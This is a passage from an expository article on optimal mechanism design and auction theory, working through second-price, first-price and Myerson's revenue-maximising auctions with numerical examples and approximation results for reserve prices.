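# Optimal Mechanism Design and Its Rules of Thumb: From Spectrum Auctions to Online Advertising

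## What a mechanism is and how auctions are compared

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. The standard example is a seller with one item and several potential buyers. If the seller knew the most each buyer would pay, the seller could name the highest of those amounts and collect it. But the seller does not know, and the buyers have no reason to say, since anyone who admits to a high figure can expect to pay it. Governments use the theory to sell radio frequencies, and search engines use it to sell advertising positions, because they too do not know what buyers would pay. In sales as large as those of radio frequencies, even a small percentage gain can be worth billions of dollars, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats*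 (2020).

### Values, rules and goals

A bidder's value is the most she would pay for the item. In the basic model this value is private, meaning that only she knows it and that learning what others think of the item would not change it. This assumption fits a painting someone wants to hang at home better than an oil lease, where the results of a rival's geological test would change what a bidder thinks the lease is worth. The seller's beliefs about each value are described by a prior, a probability distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that the value is x or less. The usual textbook prior is uniform on [0,1], so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and F(x) = x. The unit can be a dollar or a million dollars.

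A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' messages into an outcome and payments. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) compares it to a machine that processes messages, whether they are true or false. In an auction, the messages are bids and the outcome is who wins, if anyone. A bidder's utility is her value if she wins, or zero if she loses, minus her payment in either case. The basic model also assumes bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average utility.

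Designers mostly aim to maximize either welfare or revenue. Welfare is the total value of the outcome to those who receive the items, so with a single item it is the winner's value. Payments cancel out because the seller receives what the winner pays. If someone with a value of 10 buys the item for 6, the buyer gains 4 and the seller gains 6, for a total of 10. Revenue is the sum of the payments. The two goals conflict even with only one buyer. If the buyer's value is uniform on [0,1], giving the item away produces an average welfare of 1/2 and no revenue. A fixed price of 1/2 earns 1/4 on average but lowers average welfare to 3/8, because a buyer with a value below 1/2 does not buy.

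Whatever the seller's goal, participation is voluntary, so no bidder may expect less from bidding than the zero she gets by not taking part (economists call this condition individual rationality). The designer must also be able to predict the bids. The safest prediction comes from a truthful mechanism, in which reporting one's true value is best whatever the others do, so a bidder needs to know only her own value. Bayesian equilibrium is a weaker basis for prediction. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each bidder has a plan that assigns a bid to every value she might have, and each plan maximizes her expected utility given the prior and the other bidders' plans. She must therefore also know the prior and trust the others to have worked out their plans correctly.

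### The second-price auction

If an auction gives an item for free to whoever reports the highest value, a bidder who values it at $10 should report the highest number she can think of, as Hartline (2013) points out in *Mechanism Design and Approximation*. The auction therefore needs a payment that discourages exaggeration. Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), proposed a rule for sealed bids in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

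To see that this second-price auction is truthful, take a bidder with value v and let p be the highest bid among her rivals. If p is below v, every bid above p wins the item at price p and leaves her v − p, while every bid below p leaves her nothing, so no bid does better than v. If p is above v, winning would leave her with a loss of p − v, so she does better to lose, as she will if she bids v. If p equals v, she ends with zero whether she wins or loses. Bidding v is therefore optimal whatever her rivals bid, and she does not need to know their bids.

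This is because her bid affects only whether she wins, while her rivals' bids set the price she pays. If her value is 10 and the highest rival bid is 8, a truthful bid gains her 2. Bidding 7 would lose the auction, and no bid could bring the price below 8. A truthful bidder never pays more than her value, so she never regrets taking part. The highest bid comes from the bidder with the highest value, so the auction maximises welfare for every possible set of values, and the seller does not need to know the prior. When values are private, the ascending auction has the same outcome, because each bidder stays in until the price reaches her value and the last rival drops out at the second-highest value.

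Vickrey thought it also mattered that the rule saves bidders the effort of studying one another. He recognized that the proof assumes bidders do not collude, and that a dishonest seller could insert a false bid just under the top one. To guard against false bids, Vickrey wanted a trustworthy third party to receive and certify the bids. He also considered charging the third-highest bid, which would not be an improvement because bidders would then gain by bidding above their values and would again have to guess what the others were doing.

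### The first-price auction

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. If she bids her full value, she gains nothing by winning. A lower bid increases her gain if she wins but makes winning less likely, to a degree that depends on the other bids. No single bid is best against everything her rivals might do, so the analyst has to look for a Bayesian equilibrium.

Suppose two bidders have independent values, uniform on [0,1], and the second always bids half her value. If the first has value v and bids b, with b no higher than 1/2, she wins whenever the second bidder's value is below 2b. This has probability 2b, so her expected utility is 2b(v − b). The derivative is 2v − 4b, which is zero at b = v/2. Bidding above 1/2 only raises the price she pays, since 1/2 already beats every bid her rival can make. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best reply to a rival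 who does the same, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid this way. With N bidders and the same prior, Vickrey found that each bids (N − 1)/N of her value, so ten bidders would each bid nine-tenths of their values.

The first-price and second-price auctions both earn 1/3 on average. The higher of two independent draws from the uniform prior averages 2/3, and the lower averages 1/3. The second-price auction collects the lower value, and the first-price auction collects half the higher value.

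The two auctions can bring in different prices in any single sale. With values of 0.9 and 0.3, the first-price auction brings in 0.45 and the second-price auction 0.30. With values of 0.9 and 0.8, they bring in 0.45 and 0.80. The prices agree on average because, when the winner's value is 0.9, the loser's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.9, and so averages 0.45. The first-price winner in effect bids her estimate of the runner-up's value. The second-price auction is riskier for the seller because, with two bidders, its price has four times the variance, by Vickrey's formula for the equivalent ascending auction.

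### Revenue equivalence

The tie at 1/3 is an instance of the revenue-equivalence theorem. As Klemperer (1999) states it in *Auction Theory*, the theorem assumes a given number of risk-neutral bidders who draw their private information independently from one common, continuous distribution. Any two auctions then have the same expected revenue if, in both, the item always goes to the bidder with the highest value and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects zero utility. Each bidder's expected payment, given her value, is also the same in both.

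The theorem follows from what happens when one bidder imitates another. Write Q(v) for the probability that a bidder with value v wins, and U(v) for her expected utility. A bidder with a slightly higher value, v + ε, can copy the bid of a bidder with value v. She then wins equally often and pays the same, but each win is worth ε more to her, so U(v + ε) is at least U(v) + εQ(v). Imitation in the other direction gives a matching upper bound, and as ε shrinks the two bounds converge, so utility rises with value at the rate Q(v). Expected utility is therefore the utility of the lowest type plus the area under Q up to v, whatever the payment rule. In the uniform example with two bidders, Q(v) = v, so U(v) = v²/2. A bidder's expected payment is the expected value she wins minus her expected utility, or v² − v²/2 = v²/2. Averaged over all values, this is 1/6 per bidder, or 1/3 in total.

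The same calculation works for less common formats. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays her bid but only the highest bidder gets the item, much as in a lobbying contest. The equilibrium bid is then v²/2, so a bidder with a value of 0.8 pays 0.32 whether she wins or not, and the seller again earns 1/3 on average.

Sellers still have reason to argue about formats, because the assumptions often fail. Risk-averse bidders bid more in a first-price auction, since they will give up some profit for a better chance of winning, but their best bid in a second-price auction does not change. Klemperer concludes that a risk-neutral seller facing such bidders should prefer the first-price format. The format also matters when bidders are not alike. Vickrey studied a case where one bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and the other's is a fixed number a that both bidders know. The first-price auction earns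 more than the second-price auction when a is above about 0.43 and less when a is below that. Unlike the second-price auction, it also sometimes gives the item to the bidder who values it less.

Bidders must also find the equilibrium. Hartline ran a first-price auction in class with 21 students, giving each a value between 0 and 4, pairing their bids at random and paying winners their profit in real dollars. The students tended to bid more than half their values, as subjects in other experiments do. Risk aversion or misjudgement could explain the high bids, and one classroom session is not enough to distinguish between them.

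### The revelation principle

Revenue equivalence compares auctions that pick the same winner. A seller who wants the best of all auctions must choose from a much larger set, since auctions can have any number of rounds, entry fees and kinds of message. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, observed that the problem looks unmanageable because nothing limits the size or complexity of the bidders' strategies. The revelation principle removes this difficulty by relating every mechanism to a direct mechanism, in which bidders only report their values. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium and produces the same outcome.

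The proof constructs a new mechanism in which each bidder reports her value. The mechanism computes the message she would have sent in the original equilibrium, then applies the original rules to everyone's messages. If a bidder could gain by lying about her value, she could also have gained in the original game by playing as though she had a different value, which is impossible in equilibrium.

The course notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) give an example in which the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. Each bidder's best bid is then half her value, whatever the others bid. The direct version takes reported values, halves them, and charges the winner twice the second-highest result, which is the second-highest value, so it is the second-price auction. Doing the same to the two-bidder first-price auction gives a direct mechanism that bids half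 of whatever each bidder reports. Honesty is a best reply to an honest rival in this mechanism, but a bidder with a value of 0.9 who knew that her rival would report 0.1 should report only slightly more than 0.1. The direct mechanism inherits the kind of equilibrium the original had, so honesty is best regardless of what others report only if the original had dominant strategies.

Instead of every conceivable auction, Myerson had to consider only two functions of the reported values: each bidder's chance of winning and her payment. They must satisfy three conditions: the chances add up to no more than one, every bidder is willing to take part, and no bidder expects to gain by lying. By revenue equivalence, the winning chances determine the payments once the lowest types' utility is fixed, so he only had to choose who should win for each set of values. Myerson's solution for one item ranks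 bidders by virtual value, which is a bidder's value minus a correction for her private information. With a regular prior, the resulting auction is also truthful in the strict sense.

The principle guarantees that the direct mechanism has an honest equilibrium matching the original, but there may be other, worse equilibria, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that participants might play one of those. The construction can also depend on the prior. A seller who knows the prior loses nothing by restricting the choice to mechanisms with honest reporting, but one who does not know it cannot build the halving device, which is right only for two bidders with uniform values. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) shows that this can matter a great deal when one buyer faces one seller and nobody subsidises the trade. Picking one of the two at random to make a take-it-or-leave-it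 offer secures at least half the gains from trade that the best mechanism designed for the prior would achieve, whereas direct mechanisms that must work for every prior guarantee no positive share.

### Optimal mechanisms as designs and as benchmarks

*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2019) distinguishes two uses for an optimal mechanism. The first is as a design to copy, either whole or in its useful features. The second-price auction is simple enough to copy whole, but many optimal mechanisms are not. For example, the VCG auction, which extends the second-price rule to several different items, would require each bidder to report about a million numbers in a sale of 20 items.

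An optimum that nobody can implement is still useful as a benchmark, the level of welfare or revenue against which analysts measure simpler mechanisms. A mechanism's approximation ratio is the share of the benchmark it guarantees in the worst case considered. For example, a lottery might give an item to one of four bidders, each with an equal chance of winning. If their values are 100, 1, 1 and 1, the welfare benchmark is 100 and the lottery produces 25.75 on average, or 25.75 percent of the benchmark. As the three small values approach zero, the share falls towards 25 percent. It cannot fall below that because the bidder with the highest value wins a quarter of the time, so the lottery's approximation ratio is 1/4. (Some authors use the reciprocal and call the lottery a 4-approximation.) If all four values were equal, the same lottery would achieve the full benchmark, so a mechanism can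 perform much better in a particular sale than its worst-case ratio.

The benchmark is easier to set for welfare than for revenue because the second-price auction gives the most welfare for every set of values, while no auction does the same for revenue. The best price for a single buyer is 1/2 if her value is uniform on [0,1] and 50 if it is uniform on [0,100], so the revenue benchmark changes with the prior. When the seller does not know the prior, a mechanism's revenue is therefore measured as a share of the best mechanism's revenue under each prior, and its guarantee is the lowest of these shares.

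Hartline defends comparing auctions by a share, though economists have more often used the lowest absolute revenue or the largest possible loss. If values can be arbitrarily small, the lowest revenue is zero for every mechanism, and if they can be arbitrarily large, the possible loss is unlimited, so neither measure distinguishes good auctions from bad ones. Critics object that a ratio depends on where zero is set. That choice is fairly natural in a sale, since the seller earns zero by not selling.

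## The revenue-maximising auction for one item

With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], the second-price auction earns 1/3 on average. Myerson found an auction that earns more and proved that no other auction can do better. His main result assumes that bidders are risk-neutral, that their values are independent, and that the seller knows each bidder's prior F. It also uses the prior's density f(v), which measures how likely values close to v are. For the uniform prior on [0,1], the density is 1 everywhere on that interval. In the examples below, an unsold item is worth nothing to the seller.

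### From bids to virtual values

A truthful rule must be monotone, meaning that a higher report never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. Let x(v) be her chance of winning when she reports v and her rivals' reports are fixed. Suppose x(5) were 60 percent and x(8) only 40 percent. A bidder with a value of 5 would pay at most 1 for the extra 20 percentage points, while a bidder with a value of 8 would pay up to 1.6. If the extra charge were low enough for the first bidder to report 5, the second would also report 5 instead of her true value.

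The rule for choosing the winner also determines the payments, by the argument behind revenue equivalence. If a bidder with the lowest possible value gains nothing, a bidder with value v must pay v·x(v) minus the area under x up to v, where x(v) is her probability of winning. In most auctions x jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold c. For a winner with value v, the area is then v − c, so she pays v − (v − c) = c, the lowest bid that would still have won.

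The seller's expected revenue from this bidder is the average of v·x(v) minus the average of that area. The chance x(z) given to a particular value z counts towards the area for every type above z, and those types have a total probability of 1 − F(z). Expected revenue is therefore

∫ x(v) [v f(v) − (1 − F(v))] dv = ∫ x(v) [v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)] f(v) dv.

Brown University's *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025) gives the full calculation, which uses the virtual value, φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v). Summing over bidders shows that the expected revenue of any truthful auction equals the expected virtual value of the winner, counting zero when the seller keeps the item.

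This equality holds only on average. A single buyer with a uniform value who faces a price of 1/2 pays 1/2 whether her value is 0.6 or 0.9, but her virtual value is 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Her virtual value averages 1/2 over all the values at which she buys.

The seller can now choose the best allocation for each set of reports separately, giving the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keeping it if every virtual value is negative. This rule is monotone as long as virtual values rise with values. The seller can then charge the winner the lowest bid that would still have won, which makes honest reporting best for each bidder whatever the others do.

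### The correction as rent

The term (1 − F(v))/f(v) is the rent that selling to a bidder with value v leaves to bidders with higher values. Suppose a seller with plenty of copies faces 100 buyers, with values of 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to a dollar, and must charge them all the same price. At 70 cents, 31 people buy. Cutting the price to 69 cents adds one buyer, who pays 69 cents, but the other 31 each pay a cent less, so the seller gains 38 cents. For a uniform prior on [0,1], the virtual value is 2v − 1, which is also 0.38 at v = 0.69. Cutting the price from 31 cents to 30 adds a buyer who pays 30 cents, but the 70 people who would have bought anyway each pay a cent less, so the seller loses 40 cents. The virtual value at 0.30 is −0.40.

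The virtual value is thus marginal revenue, the extra income from serving one more customer. *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* (Bulow and Roberts, 1989) used this to relate auctions to ordinary monopoly pricing. It treated each bidder as a separate market, where the probability that her value exceeds a price corresponds to the quantity sold at that price. A seller with one item should sell where marginal revenue is highest, as a monopolist with limited stock does.

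The seller has to leave bidders this rent because a bidder with a high value can imitate one with a lower value. The correction is zero at the top of the range, since nobody has a higher value.

### Two similar bidders

In the earlier example of two bidders with uniform values on [0,1], both have the virtual value 2v − 1, so the bidder with the higher value also has the higher virtual value. The virtual value is zero at v = 1/2, so the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2. The winner pays 1/2 or the other bid, whichever is higher. Hartline (2013) works out the revenue case by case in *Optimal Mechanisms*, and the table adds the same cases without a reserve.

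| Values | Probability | Average revenue, no reserve | Average revenue, reserve of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| One below, one above | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All cases | 1 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

The seller loses a sale when both values are below the reserve, but the average price doubles when only one is above it. Average welfare falls from 2/3 to 7/12 because the item sometimes stays unsold, and the bidders' combined utility falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

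The reserve is the monopoly price, the take-it-or-leave-it price that earns the most on average from a single buyer. A price p earns p(1 − F(p)) on average, which is highest where 1 − F(p) − p·f(p) = 0. Dividing by f(p) gives φ(p) = 0. A seller who could use the item would set a higher reserve. If the item were worth 0.2 to the seller, the reserve would solve 2r − 1 = 0.2, giving r = 0.6.

The optimal reserve does not depend on the number of bidders. A small change in the reserve r matters only when every bidder but one has a value below r, and the seller then faces the same choice as with a single buyer. With n bidders, revenue changes with r at the rate n·F(r)ⁿ⁻¹ × [1 − F(r) − r·f(r)]. The number of bidders affects only the factor outside the brackets, so the optimal reserve, where the bracketed term is zero, stays the same. Extra bidders do make the reserve less important. With ten bidders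 whose values are uniform on [0, 1], the chance that exactly one value exceeds the optimal reserve of 1/2 is about 1 percent.

### When the higher bid loses

If bidders have different priors, ranking them by virtual value can give a different order from ranking them by value. Suppose a small firm's value is uniform on [0,1] and a large firm's is uniform on [0,2]. The large firm's density is 1/2, so its virtual value is v − (1 − v/2)/(1/2) = 2v − 2, while the small firm's is still 2v − 1. If the small firm has a value of 0.8 and the large firm 1.2, their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, and the small firm wins. It pays 0.7, the bid at which its virtual value would equal the large firm's 0.4.

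A second-price auction would have sold to the large firm for 0.8, so in this sale the optimal auction earns less. It earns more when the large firm has a high value. If that value were 1.8, the second-price auction would still earn 0.8, but in the optimal auction the large firm would pay 1.3, because it must outbid the small one by 1/2. Myerson explains this handicap as a way to discourage bidders with a high upper limit from understating high values. Averaged over all values, the optimal auction earns 31/48, or about 0.65, against about 0.42 for the second-price auction without a reserve.

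Bulow and Roberts give a more extreme case, in which one bidder's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 and the other's between 10 and 30. In an ascending auction, the stronger bidder always wins and pays 5 on average. A minimum bid of 15 raises average revenue to 11.25. The optimal auction earns about 12.08 on average, but to earn that much it must sometimes sell to the weaker bidder, who never values the item more than the stronger bidder does.

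Few sellers would be comfortable running such an auction. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen note that it may be too hard to understand for real use, and that a high bid can lose even when it clears its reserve. In the example, the seller would have to tell the large firm that its bid of 1.2 had lost to a rival paying 0.7 because of the seller's opinion of what large firms can afford. The large firm might then bid through a subsidiary that looked small. A government would also have to defend giving the item to a firm that values it at 0.8 instead of one that values it at 1.2. Most of the extra revenue does not depend on letting a lower bid win. A second-price auction with separate reserves of 1/2 and 1 earns 0.625 on average and never sells to the lower of two bids that clear their reserves.

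### Two-peaked priors and ironing

A prior is regular if its virtual value never falls as the buyer's value rises. The University of Edinburgh's *Optimal Auctions* lists the uniform, exponential and truncated normal priors as regular. Regularity can fail when buyers fall into two distinct groups, one with low values and one with high values, with few buyers in between.

Suppose each bidder has a value of 6 with probability 0.4, 8 with probability 0.1 and 10 with probability 0.5. Because there are only three possible values, the seller has to work out marginal revenue by counting buyers. Among ten typical buyers, a price of 10 sells to five and earns 50, a price of 8 sells to six and earns 48, and a price of 6 sells to all ten and earns 60. Cutting the price from 10 to 8 adds one buyer but lowers revenue by 2, while cutting it from 8 to 6 adds four buyers and raises revenue by 12, or 3 per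 added buyer. The virtual values are therefore 3 for a value of 6, −2 for a value of 8 and 10 for a value of 10. If the seller ranked bidders by these numbers, a bidder with a value of 8 would do better to report 6.

Myerson's remedy, known as ironing, replaces the virtual values in the troublesome range with their average. Among the five buyers with values of 6 or 8, the average is (4 × 3 − 2)/5 = 2, so the seller treats both values as having a virtual value of 2. Now let two such bidders compete for one item:

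- If both have a value of 10, the seller draws lots and the winner pays 10.
- If both have a value of 6 or 8, the seller draws lots and the winner pays 6.
- If only one has a value of 10, she wins and pays 8. By reporting 6 she would have had a half chance of winning at a price of 6, which is worth 2 to her, so the seller must leave her a gain of 2.

These cases have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so average revenue is 8. The best second-price auction here has a reserve of 10 and earns 7.5. Bulow and Roberts add that the draw need not be fair. The seller could always favour the bidder whose name comes first in the alphabet and, with suitable payments, expect the same revenue.

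For a continuous prior, the seller can plot the revenue from each posted price against the share of buyers who accept it, and draw a straight line across any dip in the curve. The slope of that line is the ironed virtual value. *Single-Parameter Optimal Revenue (continued)* (Goldner, 2022) shows that a seller can reach any point on the line by choosing at random between the prices at its two ends. In the three-value example, a price of 8 sells 60 percent of the time and earns 4.8 per buyer. Charging 10 with probability 80 percent and 6 otherwise sells just as often but earns 5.2 per buyer.

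### Testing the assumptions

If the seller has the wrong prior, each bidder still does best to report her true value and never regrets taking part because, as Myerson points out, the payment formula does not contain the densities. The mistake can lower the seller's revenue substantially, however. Suppose there is one buyer and the seller believes her value is uniform on [0,1] when it is really uniform on [0,2]. The seller charges 1/2 and earns 0.375 on average, when a price of 1 would have earned 0.5. With the opposite mistake, the seller charges 1 and almost never sells.

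Risk neutrality matters more to the choice of format. If bidders are similar and risk-neutral and the prior is regular, first-price and second-price auctions with the right reserve are both optimal. Risk-averse bidders bid higher in a first-price auction, so a second-price auction with a reserve is no longer optimal for them.

The seller must also be able to commit to never selling the item if no bid meets the reserve. If both bids fall below the reserve of 1/2, the seller knows that somebody would still pay something and has an incentive to make another offer. *Preliminary notes on auction design* (2008) explains that this would spoil the auction because bidders who expected a second chance would change their bids in the first round. For example, a bidder with a value of 0.6 might bid as if her value were below the reserve.

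Resale causes the most trouble when the bidder with the lower value can win. The small firm that bought the item for 0.7 could sell it to the large firm for any price up to 1.2. If both firms expected this, the small firm would have reason to bid more than its own value of 0.8, and the large firm might prefer to wait. Bulow and Roberts acknowledge that their analysis rules out such trades, but note that most models with similar bidders do not need this assumption.

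The proof also doesn't rule out collusion, because it covers only what one bidder could gain by lying alone. If two bidders with values of 0.9 and 0.8 agree that the second will stay out, the price falls from 0.8 to the reserve of 0.5. Without a reserve, it would fall to zero.

### Correlated values

Independence may be the strongest assumption. Two oil companies or two telephone operators often know similar things about a market, so a high value for one makes a high value for the other more likely. In an example from Myerson's paper, two bidders each value the item at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6.

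In his auction the item always goes to a bidder with the highest value, who pays that full value. A bidder who reports 10 must also accept a side bet, in which she receives 15 if her rival reports 10 and pays 30 if her rival reports 100. If her value really is 10, her rival's value is also 10 two times out of three, so she breaks even on the bet on average. If her value is 100, her rival's value is 10 only one time in three, so by reporting 10 she loses 15 on the bet on average. She also has a one-in-six chance of winning the item for 10, because she wins half the time when her rival also reports 10. That would give her a profit of 90, or 15 on average, which only offsets her expected loss on the bet, so she gains nothing by lying.

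The seller earns 70 on average, which is the item's full expected value to the bidder who values it most, and the bidders expect no net gain. If the seller may never pay bidders, the most any auction can earn is 66⅔, which the seller can get by refusing to sell for less than 100. The side bets are also risky, because Myerson found a second equilibrium in which both bidders always claim a value of 10, and the seller then gives the item away and pays out 20. He also gave a version of the payments designed to avoid this.

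Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, characterised when a seller can earn as much as if the bidders' values were known. The result depends on finding suitable lotteries, which serve the same purpose as Myerson's side bets. In the Bayesian version, the beliefs a bidder holds about her rivals at any one value must not be a weighted average of the beliefs she would hold at her other possible values.

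Even slight correlation can satisfy this condition. Suppose the values of 10 and 100 are still equally likely, but a bidder's rival shares her value only 51 percent of the time. The side bet can still remove all her gain, but it must now pay her about 540 or charge her about 562, for an item worth at most 100. If the values are exactly independent, no such bet works, and the seller can earn at most 75.

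Economists tend to read this result as a warning about the model. Bidders make profits in real auctions, and few would accept bets several times larger than the item's value. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) reports that Robert showed full extraction fails if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability (a cap on what the seller can make them pay).

Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, questioned the claim that full extraction is typical. Full extraction requires a bidder's beliefs about others to reveal her own value. If two types have different values but identical beliefs, they see the same odds in every side bet, so the seller cannot use bets to tell them apart. Crémer and McLean's result is typical only within a set of priors that leaves out many mixtures of its members. When the set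 includes all mixtures of its members and at least one prior in which beliefs do not reveal values, typical priors do not allow full extraction.

### Wilson's criticism

The best-known objection to this kind of design is named after the economist Robert Wilson, whom Myerson thanked for suggesting the problem of optimal auctions. Wilson's doctrine, as Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen describe it, is that a seller often doesn't have accurate knowledge of the distributions an optimal auction requires. The objection is mild when bidders are alike and the prior is regular, because the seller needs only one number, the monopoly price. When bidders differ, the seller needs a separate virtual-value function for each of them, which requires knowing the density at every possible bid.

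Densities are hard to estimate, and small errors can change the outcome. Suppose a bidder's value is 0.6, the probability of a higher value is 0.5, and the true density at 0.6 is 1. Her virtual value is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so a seller with no better bidder should sell to her. If the seller estimates the density as 0.8, the amount subtracted rises from 0.5 to 0.625 and her virtual value becomes −0.025, so the seller turns her away. *Approximation in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2010) likewise describes optimal mechanisms as finely tuned to the details of the prior and as requiring unrealistic knowledge of it. Crémer and McLean's auction requires even more knowledge, since the seller must know what every type of bidder believes about the others.

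In *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*, Wilson discussed a research programme on whether trading rules already in use are efficient across a wide range of conditions, given what the traders keep private. One such set of rules is the sealed-bid double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices.

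## Reserve prices and extra bidders as substitutes for the optimal auction

When bidders differ, a second-price auction with reserves only approximates Myerson's auction, but the seller needs to set just one reserve price per bidder. For the small and large firms in the earlier example, with values uniform on [0,1] and [0,2], separate reserves earn about 97 percent of the optimal auction's revenue. The loss can be much larger under other priors, so theorists have looked for the smallest share of optimal revenue that these auctions can earn.

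### A monopoly reserve for each bidder

In a second-price auction with separate reserves, the seller discards every bid below that bidder's reserve. The highest remaining bidder wins and pays the larger of her reserve and the next-highest remaining bid. An obvious choice is to set each reserve at the monopoly price for that bidder's prior. *Simple versus Optimal Mechanisms* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2009) shows that if values are independent and every prior is regular, monopoly reserves guarantee at least 50 percent of the optimal revenue from a single item, however many bidders take part.

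The proof, which Hartline gives in full, compares the winners of the two auctions. Both auctions sell in exactly the same cases, because a bidder clears her monopoly price when her virtual value is at least zero. The optimal auction's revenue is the average virtual value of its winner, which has two parts:

- In some sales both auctions choose the same winner. Her virtual value counts towards the revenue of both, and under regular priors the reserve auction never sells to anyone with a negative virtual value. These sales therefore contribute no more to optimal revenue than the reserve auction earns in total.
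- In the other sales the winners differ. The optimal auction's winner has a virtual value no higher than her value. In the reserve auction she cleared her reserve but lost to a higher bid, so the winner there paid at least her value. These sales also contribute no more than the reserve auction's total revenue.

Optimal revenue is therefore at most twice the revenue with monopoly reserves. The two firms are in the second case when the small firm's value is 0.8 and the large firm's is 1.2. The small firm then wins the optimal auction and pays 0.7, while the large firm wins the auction with monopoly reserves and pays 1.

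The best possible guarantee for monopoly reserves is 50 percent of the optimal revenue. Suppose one bidder's value is certainly 1, while the other's is at least z with probability 1/z, for every z from 1 to 100. Any price from 1 to 100 earns an average of 1 from the second bidder alone, and a slight change to the distribution of her value would make 1 her only monopoly price. With both reserves at 1, the seller earns 1. The optimal auction offers the second bidder the item for 100, which she accepts 1 percent of the time, and otherwise sells it to the first bidder for 1. Its average revenue is 1.99, which approaches 2 as the limit of 100 rises.

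The monopoly prices cause the problem here, since a second-price auction with reserves of 1 and 100 also earns 1.99. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen describe 50 percent as the limit for arbitrary reserves too, but this example supports that claim only when both bidders face the same reserve.

Monopoly reserves can perform badly when the prior is irregular. Suppose each of 100 bidders has a value near 9,900 with probability 1 in 10,000 and a value near 1 otherwise. With a single buyer, a price of 9,900 earns 0.99 on average, while a price near 1 earns about 1, so the monopoly price is about 1. With that reserve, the auction earns about 1.5 on average, because two bidders rarely have high values at the same time. A reserve of 9,900 earns about 98.5, because at least one bidder has a high value about 1 percent of the time.

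Better-chosen reserves restore the guarantee. Hartline describes reserves that give every bidder the same ironed virtual value and leave the item unsold about half the time. An optimal-stopping argument shows that these reserves secure at least half the optimal revenue for any independent priors, regular or not. *Sequential Posted Pricing and Multi-parameter Mechanism Design* (2009) extended such guarantees to sales of several units, and *Improved Revenue Bounds for Posted-Price and Second-Price Mechanisms* (2018) raised the guaranteed share of optimal revenue.

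### One reserve for everyone

A seller on an auction website usually has to set the same reserve for all bidders. For the two firms, the best common reserve is 0.75, which earns about 0.557, or 86 percent of the optimum. A common reserve does worse in the example with the certain value of 1. A reserve of 1 or less earns 1, and a higher one excludes the first bidder and also earns 1, so no common reserve earns much more than half of 1.99.

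Hartline and Roughgarden proved that, with independent values and regular priors, a suitable common reserve earns at least 25 percent of the optimal auction's revenue. *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing* (2015) raised the figure to 1/e, or about 37 percent. It used a stricter benchmark, the ex ante relaxation, in which the seller can sell at most one item on average but may sometimes sell several. No real auction can earn more than this benchmark.

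*Tight Approximation Ratio of Anonymous Pricing* (2018) shows that the exact guarantee for the best single take-it-or-leave-it price is about 38.2 percent of the optimal auction's revenue. A common reserve at that price earns at least as much, because competition can only raise the payment. Feng and Jin (2024), in *Beyond Regularity*, place the exact guarantee for a common reserve between 38.17 and 46.30 percent. If the priors can be irregular, even the best common reserve may earn only 1/n of the optimum when n bidders have different priors.

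### Several reserves per bidder

Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen also describe t-level auctions, which Morgenstern and Roughgarden proposed in 2015 as a compromise between separate reserves and the optimal auction. Each bidder has t reserves in increasing order, and her level is the number of them her bid clears. The item goes to the bidder at the highest level, with ties going to the highest bid. A bidder at level zero cannot win, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. With t = 1, this is the second-price auction with separate reserves.

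Suppose the small firm has reserves of 0.5 and 0.75 and the large firm has reserves of 1 and 1.25, the bids at which each firm's virtual value reaches 0 and 0.5. If their values are 0.8 and 1.2, the small firm clears both of its reserves and the large firm clears only its first. The small firm therefore wins, as in the optimal auction, and pays 0.75. Over all values, adding the second reserve recovers three-quarters of the revenue lost, relative to the optimal auction, when each firm has only one reserve.

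| Auction | Numbers to set | Average revenue from the two firms | Share of optimum | Guaranteed share under regular priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0 | 0.417 | 65% | None |
| Best common reserve | 1 | 0.557 | 86% | At least 38.2%, at most 46.3% |
| Monopoly reserve for each | 2 | 0.625 | 97% | 50% |
| Two levels | 4 | 0.641 | 99% | At least 50% |
| Optimal auction | Full priors | 0.646 | 100% | 100% |

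Morgenstern and Roughgarden proved that, when values lie between 0 and 1, a number of levels proportional to 1/ε is enough to earn within ε of the optimum, however many bidders there are. The seller must still estimate one number per level for each bidder. With two or more levels, a lower bid can also beat a higher one that clears its reserve, which is one of the features that make the optimal auction hard to defend.

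### One more bidder and no reserve

A seller could look for another bidder instead of estimating a reserve price. Bulow and Klemperer proved in 1996 that, if all bidders' values are drawn independently from the same regular prior, a second-price auction with n + 1 bidders and no reserve earns at least as much on average as the optimal auction with n bidders. Hartline presents Kirkegaard's short proof, which considers only auctions that must always sell the item.

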